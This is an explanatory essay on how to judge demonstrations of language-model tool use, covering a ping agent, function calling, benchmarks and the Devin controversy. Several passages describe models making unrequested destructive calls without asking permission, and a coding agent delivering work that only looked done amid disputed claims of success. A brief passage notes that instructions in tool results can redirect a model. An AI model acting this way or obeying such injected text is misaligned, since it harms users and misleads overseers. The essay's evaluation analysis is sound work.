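# Judging demonstrations of tool use by language models: function calling, wrappers and reliability

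## A toy demonstration of tool use, line by line

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Training on a great deal of writing and code lets it answer questions, draft software and hold a conversation, but by itself it cannot look up today's weather, change a customer's record or check whether a server is running. To get round this limit, developers add descriptions of other programs to the model's input. When the model's output contains a request for one of these programs, ordinary code runs it and sends the result back to the model as text. Developers call this tool use, and the coding assistants and customer-service systems that companies sell as "AI agents" use it.

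A working example takes very little code. In November 2025, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek published one that is easy to explain line by line on the blog of Fly.io, a cloud-hosting company. His post, *You Should Write An Agent* (Ptacek, 2025), connects a model to ping, a command included in most operating systems. Ping sends small packets to another machine, counts the ones that come back and times each round trip. Engineers use it to check whether a machine is reachable and how quickly it answers. The developer Simon Willison recommended the post the same month in *You should write an agent* (Willison, 2025). He called a simple loop of this kind the new "hello world" of AI engineering, after the tiny program that beginners write first in any programming language.

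### The parts of the program

Ptacek starts with a small chatbot that has no tools, written in about 15 lines of Python. The program keeps a list called `context`. Each time the user types a line, the program adds it to the list, sends the whole list to OpenAI's GPT-5 and adds the reply to the list.

The program needs the list because the model keeps nothing between requests. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a tutorial that builds a similar program, includes a version without a list. The user says that a shirt is blue, then asks what colour it is, and the model replies that it has no way to know. Once the program resends the earlier lines, the model answers correctly. Ptacek also shows that the model's apparent memory is a list, which the program's author can fill however they like. His program keeps two lists, one opening with an instruction to tell only the truth and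 the other with an instruction to tell only lies. It picks one at random for each question and records every reply in both. The user asked for 2+2 and got 4, then asked if the model was sure and got "Absolutely—it's 5."

Then comes the tool, which in this setting means any program or service that a model can ask to have run. The model learns of it only through a description, which OpenAI's interface takes in JSON, a text format for structured data. Ptacek's description, somewhat shortened, looks like this:

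```
{ "name": "ping", "type": "function",
  "description": "ping some host on the internet",
  "parameters": { "host": "hostname or IP" } }
```

The program sends this with every request. The full version also marks `host` as text that the model has to supply. The description includes nothing about what ping's output looks like or when pinging would be useful.

A short function does the actual work. Without its error handling, it amounts to this:

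```python
def ping(host):
    run = subprocess.run(["ping", "-c", "5", host], text=True,
                         stdout=PIPE, stderr=STDOUT)
    return run.stdout
```

This is a thin wrapper, meaning code that passes a model's request to an existing program and returns the output, adding almost nothing of its own. The function fixes the command and the number of packets (five), and the model supplies only the host. If ping fails, the function returns the error message as ordinary text, so the model's next output can take the failure into account.

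The last part is the loop. With the bookkeeping removed and the names simplified:

```python
reply = ask_model(context, tools)
while calls := requests_in(reply):
    for call in calls:
        context += [call, run_ping(call)]
    reply = ask_model(context, tools)
print(reply)
```

The program sends the list and the tool description to the model. If the reply contains requests to run ping, the program runs ping, adds each request and its result to the list, and sends everything again. When a reply contains no requests, the loop ends and the user sees the text.

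A request of this kind is a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, here `ping` and something like `google.com`. The model has no connection to the network and runs nothing. OpenAI's official guide, *Function calling*, describes the same sequence as a conversation between the developer's application and the model, in which the application executes the tool. Function calling is a provider's interface that accepts tool descriptions and returns tool calls in a fixed format. Providers train their models on that format and can also constrain the output to fit it.

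The model receives only the text that the wrapper returns from a tool, so its final answer reads the same whether or not the tool is real. In the Educated Guesswork tutorial, the agent reports a room temperature of 25°C, but there is no thermometer, and the function always returns 25. OpenAI's sample code includes a horoscope tool that returns the same prediction for every star sign, that it will befriend a baby otter next Tuesday. Both are reasonable ways to teach the mechanism. Ptacek's tool is real, but a viewer learns that from the code.

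### The recorded run

Ptacek typed "describe our connectivity to google". The model replied with a short status report listing zero packet loss for every host tested and average round trips of about 10 milliseconds to 8.8.8.8, 31 to www.google.com and 36 to google.com. It also said that DNS, the system that turns site names into numeric addresses, was working, and concluded that connectivity was healthy.

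He then added one line of code to log each tool call, and asked again. The log showed three calls, to google.com, www.google.com and 8.8.8.8, the same hosts as in the earlier report. Ptacek was understandably astonished. The user had named only a company, and the program neither lists hosts to try nor tells the model to try more than one. The hosts were also well chosen, because 8.8.8.8 is the numeric address of Google's public DNS service, so pinging it doesn't require looking up a name. If the two names had failed while the number worked, an engineer would have suspected DNS first.

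The summary holds up a little less well on close reading. The wrapper sends five packets to each host, so the verdict of "healthy" rests on 15 packets. The summary mentions "minimal jitter" (variation in delay) just after recording that replies from google.com took 28.3 to 60.1 milliseconds, a spread it calls one mild spike. The post does not reproduce ping's raw output, so readers cannot check the figures against it, and Ptacek cuts the text of the second answer. None of this is a reason to doubt the run, and the figures look like the ones ping prints. How much credit ping, GPT-5 and the code between them each deserve for the figures is a separate question.

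With the tool added, the program counts as an agent under the definition Ptacek borrows from Willison, who had avoided the word for years because everyone used it differently. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model). The 15-line chatbot has the loop but no tools. The goal matters because it implies a stopping point, which in Ptacek's program is the first reply without a tool call.

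The harness is all the software around the model in an agent. Here it consists of the list, the JSON description, the wrapper and the loop. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The ping run is therefore evidence about GPT-5 inside Ptacek's few dozen lines, and the model might have performed better or worse in another harness.

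The same guide separates two questions that a test can answer: "Can we do this at all?" and "Can we still do this reliably?" The first is about capability, or what a system can do at least sometimes under good conditions. The second is about reliability, or how dependably the system does it across repeated runs, changed wording, faulty tools and unfamiliar cases. Ptacek's two runs show that GPT-5 can turn a vague question about a network into a sensible set of pings. They provide almost no evidence of how reliably it does so, because the program's author ran only one question, twice.

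The thermometer agent shows some of what a clean transcript can leave out. Its author ran it on Mistral Small, which is small enough to run on a home computer, and published the bad runs with the good. When the user asked for the current temperature without naming a room, the model sometimes made up a location, "living room", and called the tool, and at other times asked which room the user meant. When the user asked it to turn on the heat if the temperature was below a certain level, it read the thermometer and then said it could not control any device, although the harness had given it a tool for that. Telling it to use the right tool fixed this. In another run it called the heating tool, got back an empty result, and told the user that it had no access to external tools, so the author changed the tool to return a sentence confirming that the heat was on. Educated Guesswork expects a stronger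 model to need less of this help, and GPT-5 is much stronger. But the final, successful exchange looks as tidy as Ptacek's, and a reader who saw only that exchange would not know about the earlier failures.

### Whether every agent is a toy

Ptacek calls the program "clearly" a toy and asks what it is missing. A programmer could add traceroute, which maps the path that packets take, or a small database to keep the program's lists from one day to the next. He ends by asking, "Could it be every agent ever written is a toy?", and answers "Maybe!" His broader argument is that agents are easy to write. Nobody working alone could reproduce Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, but he thinks any programmer could write something like Claude Code, the company's coding agent. He suggests that replacing ping with a command shell would bring the toy surprisingly close to a coding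 agent. Each new idea takes about half an hour to try.

On how agents are built, the evidence is mostly on his side. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes at its core the same cycle: query the model, run whatever tool it requests, append the output, query again, and stop when a reply contains only a message for the user. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agents, most of them for coding, and found that none of them runs on a general-purpose agent framework. Their developers wrote the loops by hand, much as Ptacek did. The smallest of the eleven, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines and a single tool. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real bugs in open-source software, its reported results fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its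 size. (The figures come from different models and dates, so they show that a small harness can do well and can't show that size is useless.)

Larger systems mostly add protection against things going wrong. Barbaste and colleagues list safety controls, failure recovery and cost management. The ping agent doesn't limit how many times the loop may run, and it doesn't trim the list as it grows. The untrimmed list would cause problems in a long session, because a model can take in only so much text at once, and Codex may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. Harnesses with identical loops handle this very differently. *kw-bench* (2026), a comparison of four harnesses on real-world tasks, found that the leanest fed 277,000 characters of tool output back to the model over a run, while Claude Code fed back 6.78 million.

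People who build agents for a living tend to agree that the loop is simple and that the rest of the agent takes much more work. The software developer Armin Ronacher (2025), in *Agent Design Is Still Hard*, grants that the basic design is just a loop, but he calls building agents "still messy" and names testing as the hardest problem. In one of his examples, an agent reports to people through a tool that sends an email, and sometimes the model finishes without calling it. His harness now checks for this and adds a reminder to the list of messages. Willison, in *How coding agents work*, puts a simple tool loop at a few dozen lines and says a good one takes "a great deal more work than that".

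Ptacek concedes much of this himself. His list of open problems includes how to connect agents to ground truth, so that they don't wrongly treat a job as done and stop early. In a discussion of his post on the forum Hacker News, one reader remarked that the toy lets the model fill in only a host. Someone who appears to be Ptacek replied that serious code would expose all of ping's options, inside an isolated machine so that none of them could run harmful commands. Apparently the same writer also recalls building an agent to test the connectivity of the company's servers. The writer does not claim that an agent would beat a good conventional monitoring system, and concedes that "we don't use agents for this stuff right now", but maintains that getting an agent past "the 90% threshold of utility" is much easier than building such a system.

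"Toy" has two meanings in this argument. If a toy is something simple enough to build in an afternoon, then Ptacek may well be right that every agent is one, or at least has one at its centre. A toy demonstration is a working example on inputs that its maker chose, usually shown once and without a measured success rate. The length of the code doesn't determine whether a demonstration is a toy in this second sense. A product with a million lines of code and one polished video has no measured success rate, while Mini-SWE-Agent, which is barely longer than the ping program, has a score on hundreds of problems that its developers did not pick to make it look good.

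The ping run is a toy demonstration. It shows a capable model choosing three sensible hosts without instructions and writing a plausible report of the results. It leaves open what a viewer can conclude about another question, another network, or an agent with the power to change something.

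## What function-calling interfaces guarantee and what they leave open

Ptacek's ping agent contains no code for parsing the model's prose, because OpenAI's software has already separated the tool calls from the rest of the reply. In 2022 he would have had to write that code himself, along with instructions telling the model how to request a ping. Model companies have since taken over more and more of this work, so a viewer can now infer less from a working demonstration about its builder's skill.

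### How the programmer's share shrank

In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, researchers published ReAct, a way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning in words and requesting actions. Willison (2025), in *Large Language Models can run tools in your terminal with LLM 0.26*, recalls first seeing the trick there and building a version in a few dozen lines of Python. The programmer describes the tools in the prompt and makes up a notation for requesting one, such as the line `search: tallest building in Lagos`. The program stops the model after such a line and extracts the tool's name and argument, and the rest of the loop works like Ptacek's. Models weren't trained on these made-up notations, so they might add a comment on the same line, name a tool that didn't exist, or keep writing and make up the search result. The programmer had to write code to handle these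 cases and adjust the prompt until it mostly worked.

On 13 June 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its interface for developers. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) explains that the company had fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (trained them further on a particular kind of example) to detect when a request needed a function and to reply with JSON that fits the function's description. Given a `send_email` function and a request to ask Anya to coffee on Friday, the model would fill in a recipient and a body. Programmers no longer had to invent a notation, teach it through the prompt or search for it in the model's prose, but they still had to check the JSON. Willison, in *OpenAI: Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, points out that function calling did not guarantee even valid JSON. In his experience the output was usually fine, but a program had to allow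 for the times when it wasn't.

Since August 2024, developers using OpenAI's API have been able to turn on an option that removes the need to check the format of a tool call's arguments. With `strict: true` in a tool's description, the arguments always match its schema, the part of the description that lists the fields and the type of value each one takes. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes earlier workarounds, such as repeating a request until the output came back in the right format. Willison notes that the open-source projects jsonformer and llama.cpp could already enforce a schema for models with openly available weights, and OpenAI credits jsonformer and several similar projects.

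Programmers still had to write a wrapper for every service. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to model applications. Whoever runs a service can write one MCP server for it, and any application that supports the protocol can then get a list of tools from the server and send it the model's calls. Educated Guesswork shows that the tool descriptions in such a list look almost the same as handwritten ones. The application adds them to its own tools and passes everything to the model, which gets no indication of where each tool runs. In May 2025 Willison noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had all added MCP to their interfaces within eight days. Two weeks earlier, no major vendor's interface had supported it directly.

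By 2026, a person can give a model a long list of working tools without having written any of them. Some programmers have too many tools, which is a problem because each description takes up room in the model's context, the text it receives with a request, and models tend to do worse as the context fills. Ronacher (2025), in *Your MCP Doesn't Need 30 Tools*, replaced about 30 browser-control tools with a single tool that accepts program code, though he concedes that it doesn't yet beat the original. A similar tool for debugging worked better. An agent took about seven calls and 45 seconds to find why a small program crashed, then saved its steps as a script, and the second run took one call and under five seconds. A proper comparison of a few general tools with many specific ones would require running the same model in both setups.

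### From a description to a tool call

A tool description starts as JSON in the developer's program, but the model receives it as text. Educated Guesswork modified Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, to print the model's exact input and output. For Mistral Small, Ollama put the JSON list of tools between two special markers, just before the user's message. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it rewrote the list as function declarations in something like a programming language and turned the explanations into comments.

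Providers train models to use tools in general, and a model learns about particular tools from their descriptions, so it can call a `read_temperature` function that somebody wrote five minutes ago. To make the call, Mistral Small writes a marker that opens a list of tool calls, then JSON with the function's name and arguments. gpt-oss-20b writes a few sentences of reasoning, then a message addressed to the function.

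A parser finds the model's own markers in this text, extracts the name and arguments, and puts them in a separate field, where Ptacek's loop finds them. Every family of models needs a suitable parser, and it isn't always obvious which one. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) matched each model under test with a parser but found no details of the format for the Velvet models, which had reportedly been trained in tool calling. The wrong parser can make a model look incapable. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) scored Microsoft's Phi-4-mini on conversations from a standard tool-calling test, using the decoder that the test assigns to that model. The decoder found no tool calls, so the model scored zero. They conclude that a leaderboard partly measures its decoder. A failed demonstration may likewise reflect the parser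 rather than the model.

Strict mode adds constrained decoding, which acts while the model is still writing. A model produces text in tokens, chunks that are often a few characters long. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one according to those probabilities. With constrained decoding, the software first works out which tokens could still lead to valid output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. OpenAI's example is a schema with one required field, `value`, which has to be a number, and no other fields. The output then develops like this:

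| Output so far | Examples of allowed tokens | Examples of blocked tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (nothing) | `{`, `{"` | `Sure`, `[`, `42` |
| `{"val` | `ue` | `{`, `id` |
| `{"value":` | a digit, a minus sign | a quotation mark, `true` |
| `{"value": 42` | another digit, `.`, `}` | a comma, `kg` |

The comma in the last row would be fine in most JSON. Here it would have to introduce a second field, and the schema doesn't allow one.

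Suppose that in the third row the model gives a probability of 50% to a quotation mark (the start of `"unknown"`), 30% to the digit 4 and 20% to the digit 7. The software removes the quotation mark and rescales the rest, so 4 has a 60% chance and 7 has 40%. The output will fit the schema, but the model's most likely answer was that the number is unknown, which the schema gives it no way to write.

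In OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, a GPT-4 model from June 2023 matched the schema less than 40% of the time. Training alone brought a GPT-4o model from August 2024 up to 93%, and adding constrained decoding raised it to 100%. To enforce any schema, the software first converts it into a grammar, a set of rules that can keep track of nested brackets. This conversion made the first request with a new schema slow, typically taking up to 10 seconds and sometimes as long as a minute.

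The 100% guarantee of matching JSON has exceptions. The model can still refuse a request, and the output can hit a length limit before the JSON is complete. In the 2024 version, the guarantee also did not apply when the model made several calls at once. OpenAI says that the values inside the JSON can be wrong.

Required fields can make that worse. Mistral Small made up "living room" for a required field of the thermometer tool, and constrained decoding would not have stopped it. Once a model has begun a call to that tool, it can only finish by filling in some room, so it has to ask the user before it starts the call.

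### A valid refund for the wrong order

Consider a shop whose agent has a `refund` tool with two required fields, an order number and an amount. A customer has bought headphones (order 10473) and a lamp (order 10437), each for $60, and writes that the headphones arrived broken. The model calls the tool like this:

```
{ "order_id": "10437", "amount": 60 }
```

The call is valid JSON, with both fields present and of the right type, but it would pay the customer $60 for a lamp that has nothing wrong with it. A stricter schema that accepted only this customer's order numbers would also allow the call, because the customer did order the lamp.

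For the refund to have worked, four separate things have to be true:

- The call is well formed: it names an existing tool, and its arguments fit the schema.
- It is the right call, with the right order and the right amount. Sometimes the right call is no call, or a question to the customer.
- It took effect, so the payment service really did send the money.
- The model used the result correctly. If the service replies that a manager has to approve the refund, the customer shouldn't read that the money is on its way.

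A function-calling interface secures only that the call is well formed, and without constrained decoding it doesn't quite secure that.

A schema can rule out some wrong calls. OpenAI's sample tool for searching a database of orders lists every permitted column and comparison operator, so the model cannot name a column that doesn't exist. In the example, the user wants all orders from May of last year that the shop fulfilled but didn't deliver on time. The schema doesn't stop the model from searching May of the wrong year, or from comparing the expected delivery date with the shipping date instead of the arrival date. The sample instructions include the current date, so the model doesn't have to guess what "last year" means.

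Whether a call took effect depends entirely on the code behind the tool. In the Educated Guesswork thermostat example, the description of `turn_on_heat` requires a room, but in the successful run the model called it with no arguments. Nothing checked the call against the description, and the function ignores its arguments anyway. It only returns the sentence "The heat is now on", because there is no heater. The model then told the user that it had turned on the heat, which was a reasonable conclusion from the result it got. The user saw a correct-looking answer even though the call was malformed and had no effect.

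OpenAI's 2023 announcement advised developers to ask the user for confirmation before an agent sends an email, posts online or buys something. It also warned that text in a tool's result can contain instructions that lead the model to do things the user never asked for. This is a particularly bad misuse of a result, and it can happen even when the call is valid.

MCP has a field for such warnings. A server can mark a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat, but these marks are only advisory under the protocol. Kovalenko and Redchych added them to the tool descriptions for eight models, without telling the models to pay attention to them, and found no measurable change in accuracy. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three of the models and rose for the other five. They did not test an explicit instruction, which might work better.

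### When the model corrects itself

A wrong call doesn't necessarily ruin the task. Willison's May 2025 post has a good example of recovery, using a tool that queries the database behind the website of Datasette, his open-source project. The tool takes its query as ordinary text in SQL, the standard database language, so the interface accepts almost anything the model writes as well formed. Willison asked, "What has the most stars?"

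The model's first query guessed at a column named `stars`, which didn't exist, and the database returned an error. The model then called a second tool, which lists the tables and their columns, and found the correct name, `stargazers_count`. The third call used that name and got a result, and the model answered that the most-starred repository was "datasette", with 10,020 stars.

Only the first query was a wrong call, and the interface neither prevented nor fixed it. The harness passed the error message back, and the model worked out the rest without further prompting from Willison, whose command contained only the question and the database's address. In the same post, a model with a calculator tool tried a `sqrt` function, got an error because the calculator had none, and raised the number to the power of 0.5 instead. These recoveries show real capability in small, cheap models (Willison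 had just set GPT-4.1 mini as his default).

Both mistakes were easy to recover from, though, because they produced errors, and the database error came with a way to look up the answer. If the database had contained a `stars` column with last year's counts, the first query would have succeeded and the model would probably have reported an out-of-date number. The refund for the lamp would also fail without an error, and the message would confirm success. Measuring how often agents recover from the errors they do get takes repeated runs.

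### What the Berkeley leaderboard scores

The best-known test of tool calling is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues, presented it at a machine-learning conference in July 2025. Its makers announced the fourth version that month, according to the update log in G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's code, and researchers were still reporting results on it in November 2026. The weights below come from EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, which documents a tool that runs the test.

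| Part of the test | Weight | What the checker looks at | What a pass shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-live: functions chosen by experts | 10% | the structure of the call | well formed, right call |
| Live: functions and requests from users | 10% | the structure of the call | well formed, right call |
| Hallucination: no function fits | 10% | whether the model makes a call | right to make no call |
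| Multi-turn: conversations with simulated services | 30% | the state of the services after each turn | right calls, with the intended effect in the simulation |
| Agentic: web search and memory | 40% | the answer to a question | result used correctly |

In the leaderboard's single-turn parts (live and non-live), the checker compares the model's call with a reference and does not run it. Patil and colleagues chose this method so that the test could cover thousands of functions without setting them up. A call that refunded the wrong order would fail, so the leaderboard tests much more than whether the JSON is valid. A model that never called a function would get full marks on the hallucination part, so that score needs to be read together with the others.

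Models do well on single calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tested 14 models on 309 single-turn items. They averaged 78.6% when they wrote their calls in JSON and 77.0% when they wrote them as program code, which is about equal given margins of nearly five points either way. Granite 4.1 3B, a small open model from IBM, scored 87% on the non-live items in *TOUMAII* (2026), a paper about training data for tool calling, 77% on the live items and 23% on the multi-turn conversations. A demonstration with one tool and one question is much more like the non-live items than the multi-turn conversations.

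The multi-turn conversations use eight simulated services, including a file system, a travel agency and a stock-trading account. After each turn the checker compares the services with a second copy on which it has run the reference calls. It also checks that the results of the reference calls appear somewhere among the results of the model's calls. These checks test whether the calls had the intended effect in the simulation, but not what the model tells the user. A model could book the right flight, report that the flight was full, and still pass.

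Kovalenko and Redchych read the checker's code and found two further gaps. The checker does not penalize extra calls as long as the final state matches. It can also penalize caution, because the simulated user is a script that never answers questions. A model that asks before deleting a file and then waits has made no call, so it fails the turn. Of the 734 turns in the basic set of conversations, 322 require an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting files, sending messages or paying, and none of the reference solutions includes a request for confirmation.

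They then rescored the same runs, failing any conversation with a destructive call that the user hadn't requested or a write that the model had needlessly repeated. Under the official rules, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, an open model built for function calling and small enough to run on one graphics card, averaged 70.1% on the multi-turn conversations, against 64.9% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under the stricter rules, Sonnet led by 59.1% to 53.6%. The order of the open models barely changed. A budget of $100 kept the strongest commercial models out. The counts also depend on the definition of "destructive". Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls by one annotator's list and 201 by the final, broadest one.

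In another condition, the script could answer the models' questions. Haiku's average rose by 4.4 points, mostly because its questions now got replies, while models that rarely asked gained almost nothing. Hardly any of the questions were requests for permission. Of the 712 conversations that needed a destructive action, no model finished more than six with the user's approval for every such action.

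In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 200 BFCL tasks that the model MiniMax-M2.7 had attempted and disagreed with the official result on 40 of them. On the multi-turn tasks, some failures came from differences as small as punctuation, or from parts of the simulated service unrelated to the request. The team is promoting its own benchmark, which gives it a reason to look for faults, and the figure comes from a single model's runs. Even so, an error rate of one in five is large next to the gap of about five points between Sonnet and the small open model. The paper proposes replacing the single pass or fail with separate scores for calling the tool correctly, completing the task and verifying the outcome. These scores would distinguish a valid refund for the wrong order from a call that never parsed.

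## Find out who did the hard part

A demonstration of tool use, often a video or a blog post, shows the combined work of several people and programs. Someone chose the task and worded the request, someone wrote the harness, and an existing program may have done most of the computing. To judge how good the model is, a viewer first needs to know which parts of the result came from it.

It helps to first write the claim in one sentence that includes what the system received at the start and what counted as success, because people tend to drop these conditions when they repeat a result. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 was given published descriptions of 15 known flaws and exploited 13 of them in at least one of five attempts. Shortening this to "GPT-4 can hack 87% of systems" makes it false.

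The next job is to list the steps between the request and the result, and to record whether each difficult step was done by the person who set up the task, the harness, the tool or the model. The shop agent that refunds broken headphones, for example, has to read the complaint, find the order, decide whether the shop owes the customer money, and move the money. The payment service moves the money, which doesn't require a language model. If a rule in the harness approves every refund under $100, a programmer made the decision in advance, and a video of the agent refunding $60 shows only that the model can read a complaint and look up an order.

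### Two meanings of "thin wrapper"

Critics often dismiss a demonstration as a thin wrapper. They can mean two quite different things by it.

In some demonstrations of tool use, a strong existing program does the hard part and the model only adds a sentence. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the fastest drive from Lyon to Turin. The model passes the two city names to a route planner and puts the planner's answer into friendly prose. The route may be excellent, but the planner's developers deserve the credit for it, since the model has only shown that it can pick out two city names and rephrase an answer.

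At other times they mean that a few lines of code surround a model that does the work. Nothing in Mini-SWE-Agent's hundred or so lines explains how to repair a bug in somebody else's software, so the repairs have to come from the model. A critic who calls it thin is right about the code, and that can be a good objection to a company selling such a product, because a competitor could rebuild it in an afternoon. But it doesn't count against the claim that the model can repair bugs. If anything, it supports that claim, because so little else could explain the repairs.

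Only a wrapper around a strong tool undermines a claim about a model's capability. The length of the code doesn't show whether the tool or the model did the hard part. Ptacek's ping agent, for example, has only a few lines of code around ping and a few dozen around GPT-5. To find out which one did it, someone has to remove a component and run the task again.

### Four comparisons

Each of these comparisons gives a baseline, a simpler system run on the same task to show what the part under test adds.

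| Comparison | If the result hardly changes | If the result collapses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed script runs the tool, with no model | The tool did the work, and the model at most made it easier to use | The model's choices mattered, such as what to run and what to do next |
| The model works without the tool | The model already knew the answer or could work it out | The task needs the tool, but the model may or may not have used it cleverly |
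| A weaker model runs in the same harness | The task is easy, or the harness and tool carry it, so the demonstration says little about the stronger model | The stronger model supplied something that the harness could not |
| The same model gets the task with the hints removed | The model did the hinted step itself | Whoever supplied the hint did a hard part |

Suppose an agent answers 80 of 100 questions about a company's sales database. If a script with a dozen ready-made queries answers 76 of them, the model adds very little on these questions, but if the script answers only 20, the model's ability to write new queries is worth a lot. If a small, cheap model scores 79 in the same harness, the demonstration can't be used to advertise the expensive one. Now suppose the demonstration's maker looked up the right database tables and named them in the questions. If the agent scores only 45 without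 those names, the maker did a necessary part of the work on about 35 of the questions.

The drops in score from removing each part don't add up to 100%. Removing the database would bring the score to about zero, and so would removing everything that writes queries, because the task needs both. Such a drop therefore shows that a part was necessary, but not that it was sufficient or that the other parts were easy to build.

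A weaker model can also fail for a mundane reason, as Phi-4-mini did when the decoder missed its calls. Someone should read a few of the weaker model's traces (the logs of its messages, calls and results) before counting its failure in the stronger model's favour.

### Ping and a three-line script

Ptacek asked his agent to describe "our connectivity to google", and it pinged three hosts. This script does the same:

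```
ping -c 5 google.com
ping -c 5 www.google.com
ping -c 5 8.8.8.8
```

Ping prints the packet loss for each host and calculates the minimum, average and maximum round-trip times. GPT-5's report contains no other measurements. The claim that GPT-5 can measure a network connection fails on this comparison, because the model only repeated ping's figures, rounded them and called the connection healthy.

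Comparing GPT-5 with the script is slightly unfair, though, because the script's author got the three hosts from the agent's log. Someone who hadn't seen the log might well have written only `ping google.com`, and lost the check on DNS that the numeric address provides. GPT-5 chose the hosts, and that choice is the part of the run that counts as evidence about the model.

Choosing the hosts is modest work that a network engineer would do in seconds. But the engineer, or whoever wrote the script, would have to do it again for every new question. An agent that also picked sensible hosts for Wikipedia, or for a company's own mail server, would have a real advantage over the script, and Ptacek's one question can't show whether this one does. The ping tool was also necessary, because without it GPT-5 could only have declined or made up the figures. Running a weaker model in the same loop would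 show how much the choice of hosts depends on GPT-5, but the post doesn't include that run.

In *You Should Write An Agent*, Ptacek uses security scanners, programs that look for flaws in software, to make a more general point about harnesses. A programmer can write a loop that feeds each file to the model, or can let the model decide which files to open. Anyone checking a demonstration can look in its code for such a loop, which would mean that the programmer made the choices, not the model.

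### Devin's freelance job

On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, a coding agent. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) wrote that the company had tried giving Devin "real jobs on Upwork and it could do those too!" Upwork is a website where clients hire freelancers. The example was a video in which Devin writes and debugs code to run a computer-vision model, samples the output and compiles a report. The company was claiming that Devin can take a job a stranger has posted and deliver what the stranger asked for.

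The following month the software developer Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, published a video disputing this, as TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* recounts. Brown compared the job post with Devin's work. 80 Level's *“First AI Software Engineer” Creators Are Accused of Lying* quotes the post. The client wanted to run the models in a public code repository, and asked for an estimate and "detailed instructions on how to do it" on a server rented from Amazon. Cognition gave Devin only the opening sentence, about running the models, and told it to figure out the rest. Devin never received the request for instructions and delivered something else.

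With the steps laid out, the credit looks like this:

| Step | Who did it |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing a suitable job | Cognition |
| Training the vision models and writing scripts to run them | The repository's authors |
| Getting the models to run | Devin |
| Fixing an error in a file | Devin, in a file that Devin had created |
| Explaining how to run the models on the client's type of server | Nobody |

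A reader on Hacker News summarised Brown's other findings. The repository's own instructions still worked after a one-line change, so the job needed hardly any new code. Brown did what the client had asked for in about half an hour, while the timestamps in Devin's chat ran over many hours and into the next day. Brown's half hour serves as the fixed-script comparison, in which following the existing instructions was nearly enough to finish the job.

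Devin did do some of the work. The client had been unable to find compatible versions of the software that the old repository needed, and Devin got the repository running on its own machine. Another commenter on the forum said that the video contained no lies and that the false claim was in its description. That may be so, but the viewer still has to judge the claim. Others argued that a slow agent can be worth having if it costs much less than an engineer, which is true if the agent does the job the client asked for.

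The announcement also contained better evidence than the video. Devin fixed 13.86% of the bugs in a random quarter of SWE-bench, against 1.96% for the best earlier system. Earlier systems reached only 4.80% even when told exactly which files to edit, and Devin had no such help. Both the model and the harness differed, so we can't tell which was responsible for the improvement, but the results do show that the whole system could do something new for 2024.

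People outside the company later tried Devin on their own tasks. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain and colleagues describe 20 of them at the research lab Answer.AI, with 14 failures, three successes and three unclear results. In one success, Devin moved data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of a person's time. In one of the disappointments, the team asked for a small custom theme for web pages built with DaisyUI, a design library, and got a page that looked right. On closer inspection, the colours came from the library's default theme, and Devin's theme did nothing. Deleting Devin's work and reloading the page would have revealed this immediately, because the page would have looked the same.

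### Known software flaws, with and without the description

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, ran most of the comparisons that Cognition's video lacked. Their models are long out of date, but the experiment's design is still useful. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known security flaw that a system's owner hasn't yet fixed. The team collected 15 of them in open-source software and rebuilt the affected programs in a sealed-off environment. The agent was GPT-4 in a simple loop, written in 91 lines of code, with a web browser, a terminal, web search and tools for editing and running code. For most of the flaws, the team also gave it the description from the CVE database, the public catalogue of known flaws (one flaw came from an academic paper).

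| Setup | Flaws exploited in at least one of five runs |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with the description | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| GPT-4 without the description | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| Nine weaker models with the description | none |
| Two open-source security scanners | none |

A single run of GPT-4 with the description succeeded 40% of the time.

The nine zeros show that success depended mainly on the model, since the wrapper was only 91 lines. But the zeros probably overstate the gap in security knowledge, because Fang and colleagues noticed that the weaker models were much worse at using tools in general. A model that can't operate the browser never gets as far as the flaw. The scanners were also a weak baseline. Several of the flaws were in Python packages, which the scanners can't examine, and the team points out that scanners can't exploit flaws by themselves.

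Without the description, GPT-4's success rate fell from 87% to 7%. It still took about as many actions per run, so it wasn't simply giving up early. It identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases and exploited only one of those five. The researchers who originally found and described the flaws had therefore done a part of the job that GPT-4 usually couldn't. The paper's title reflects this, since it refers to one-day vulnerabilities, which by definition have published descriptions.

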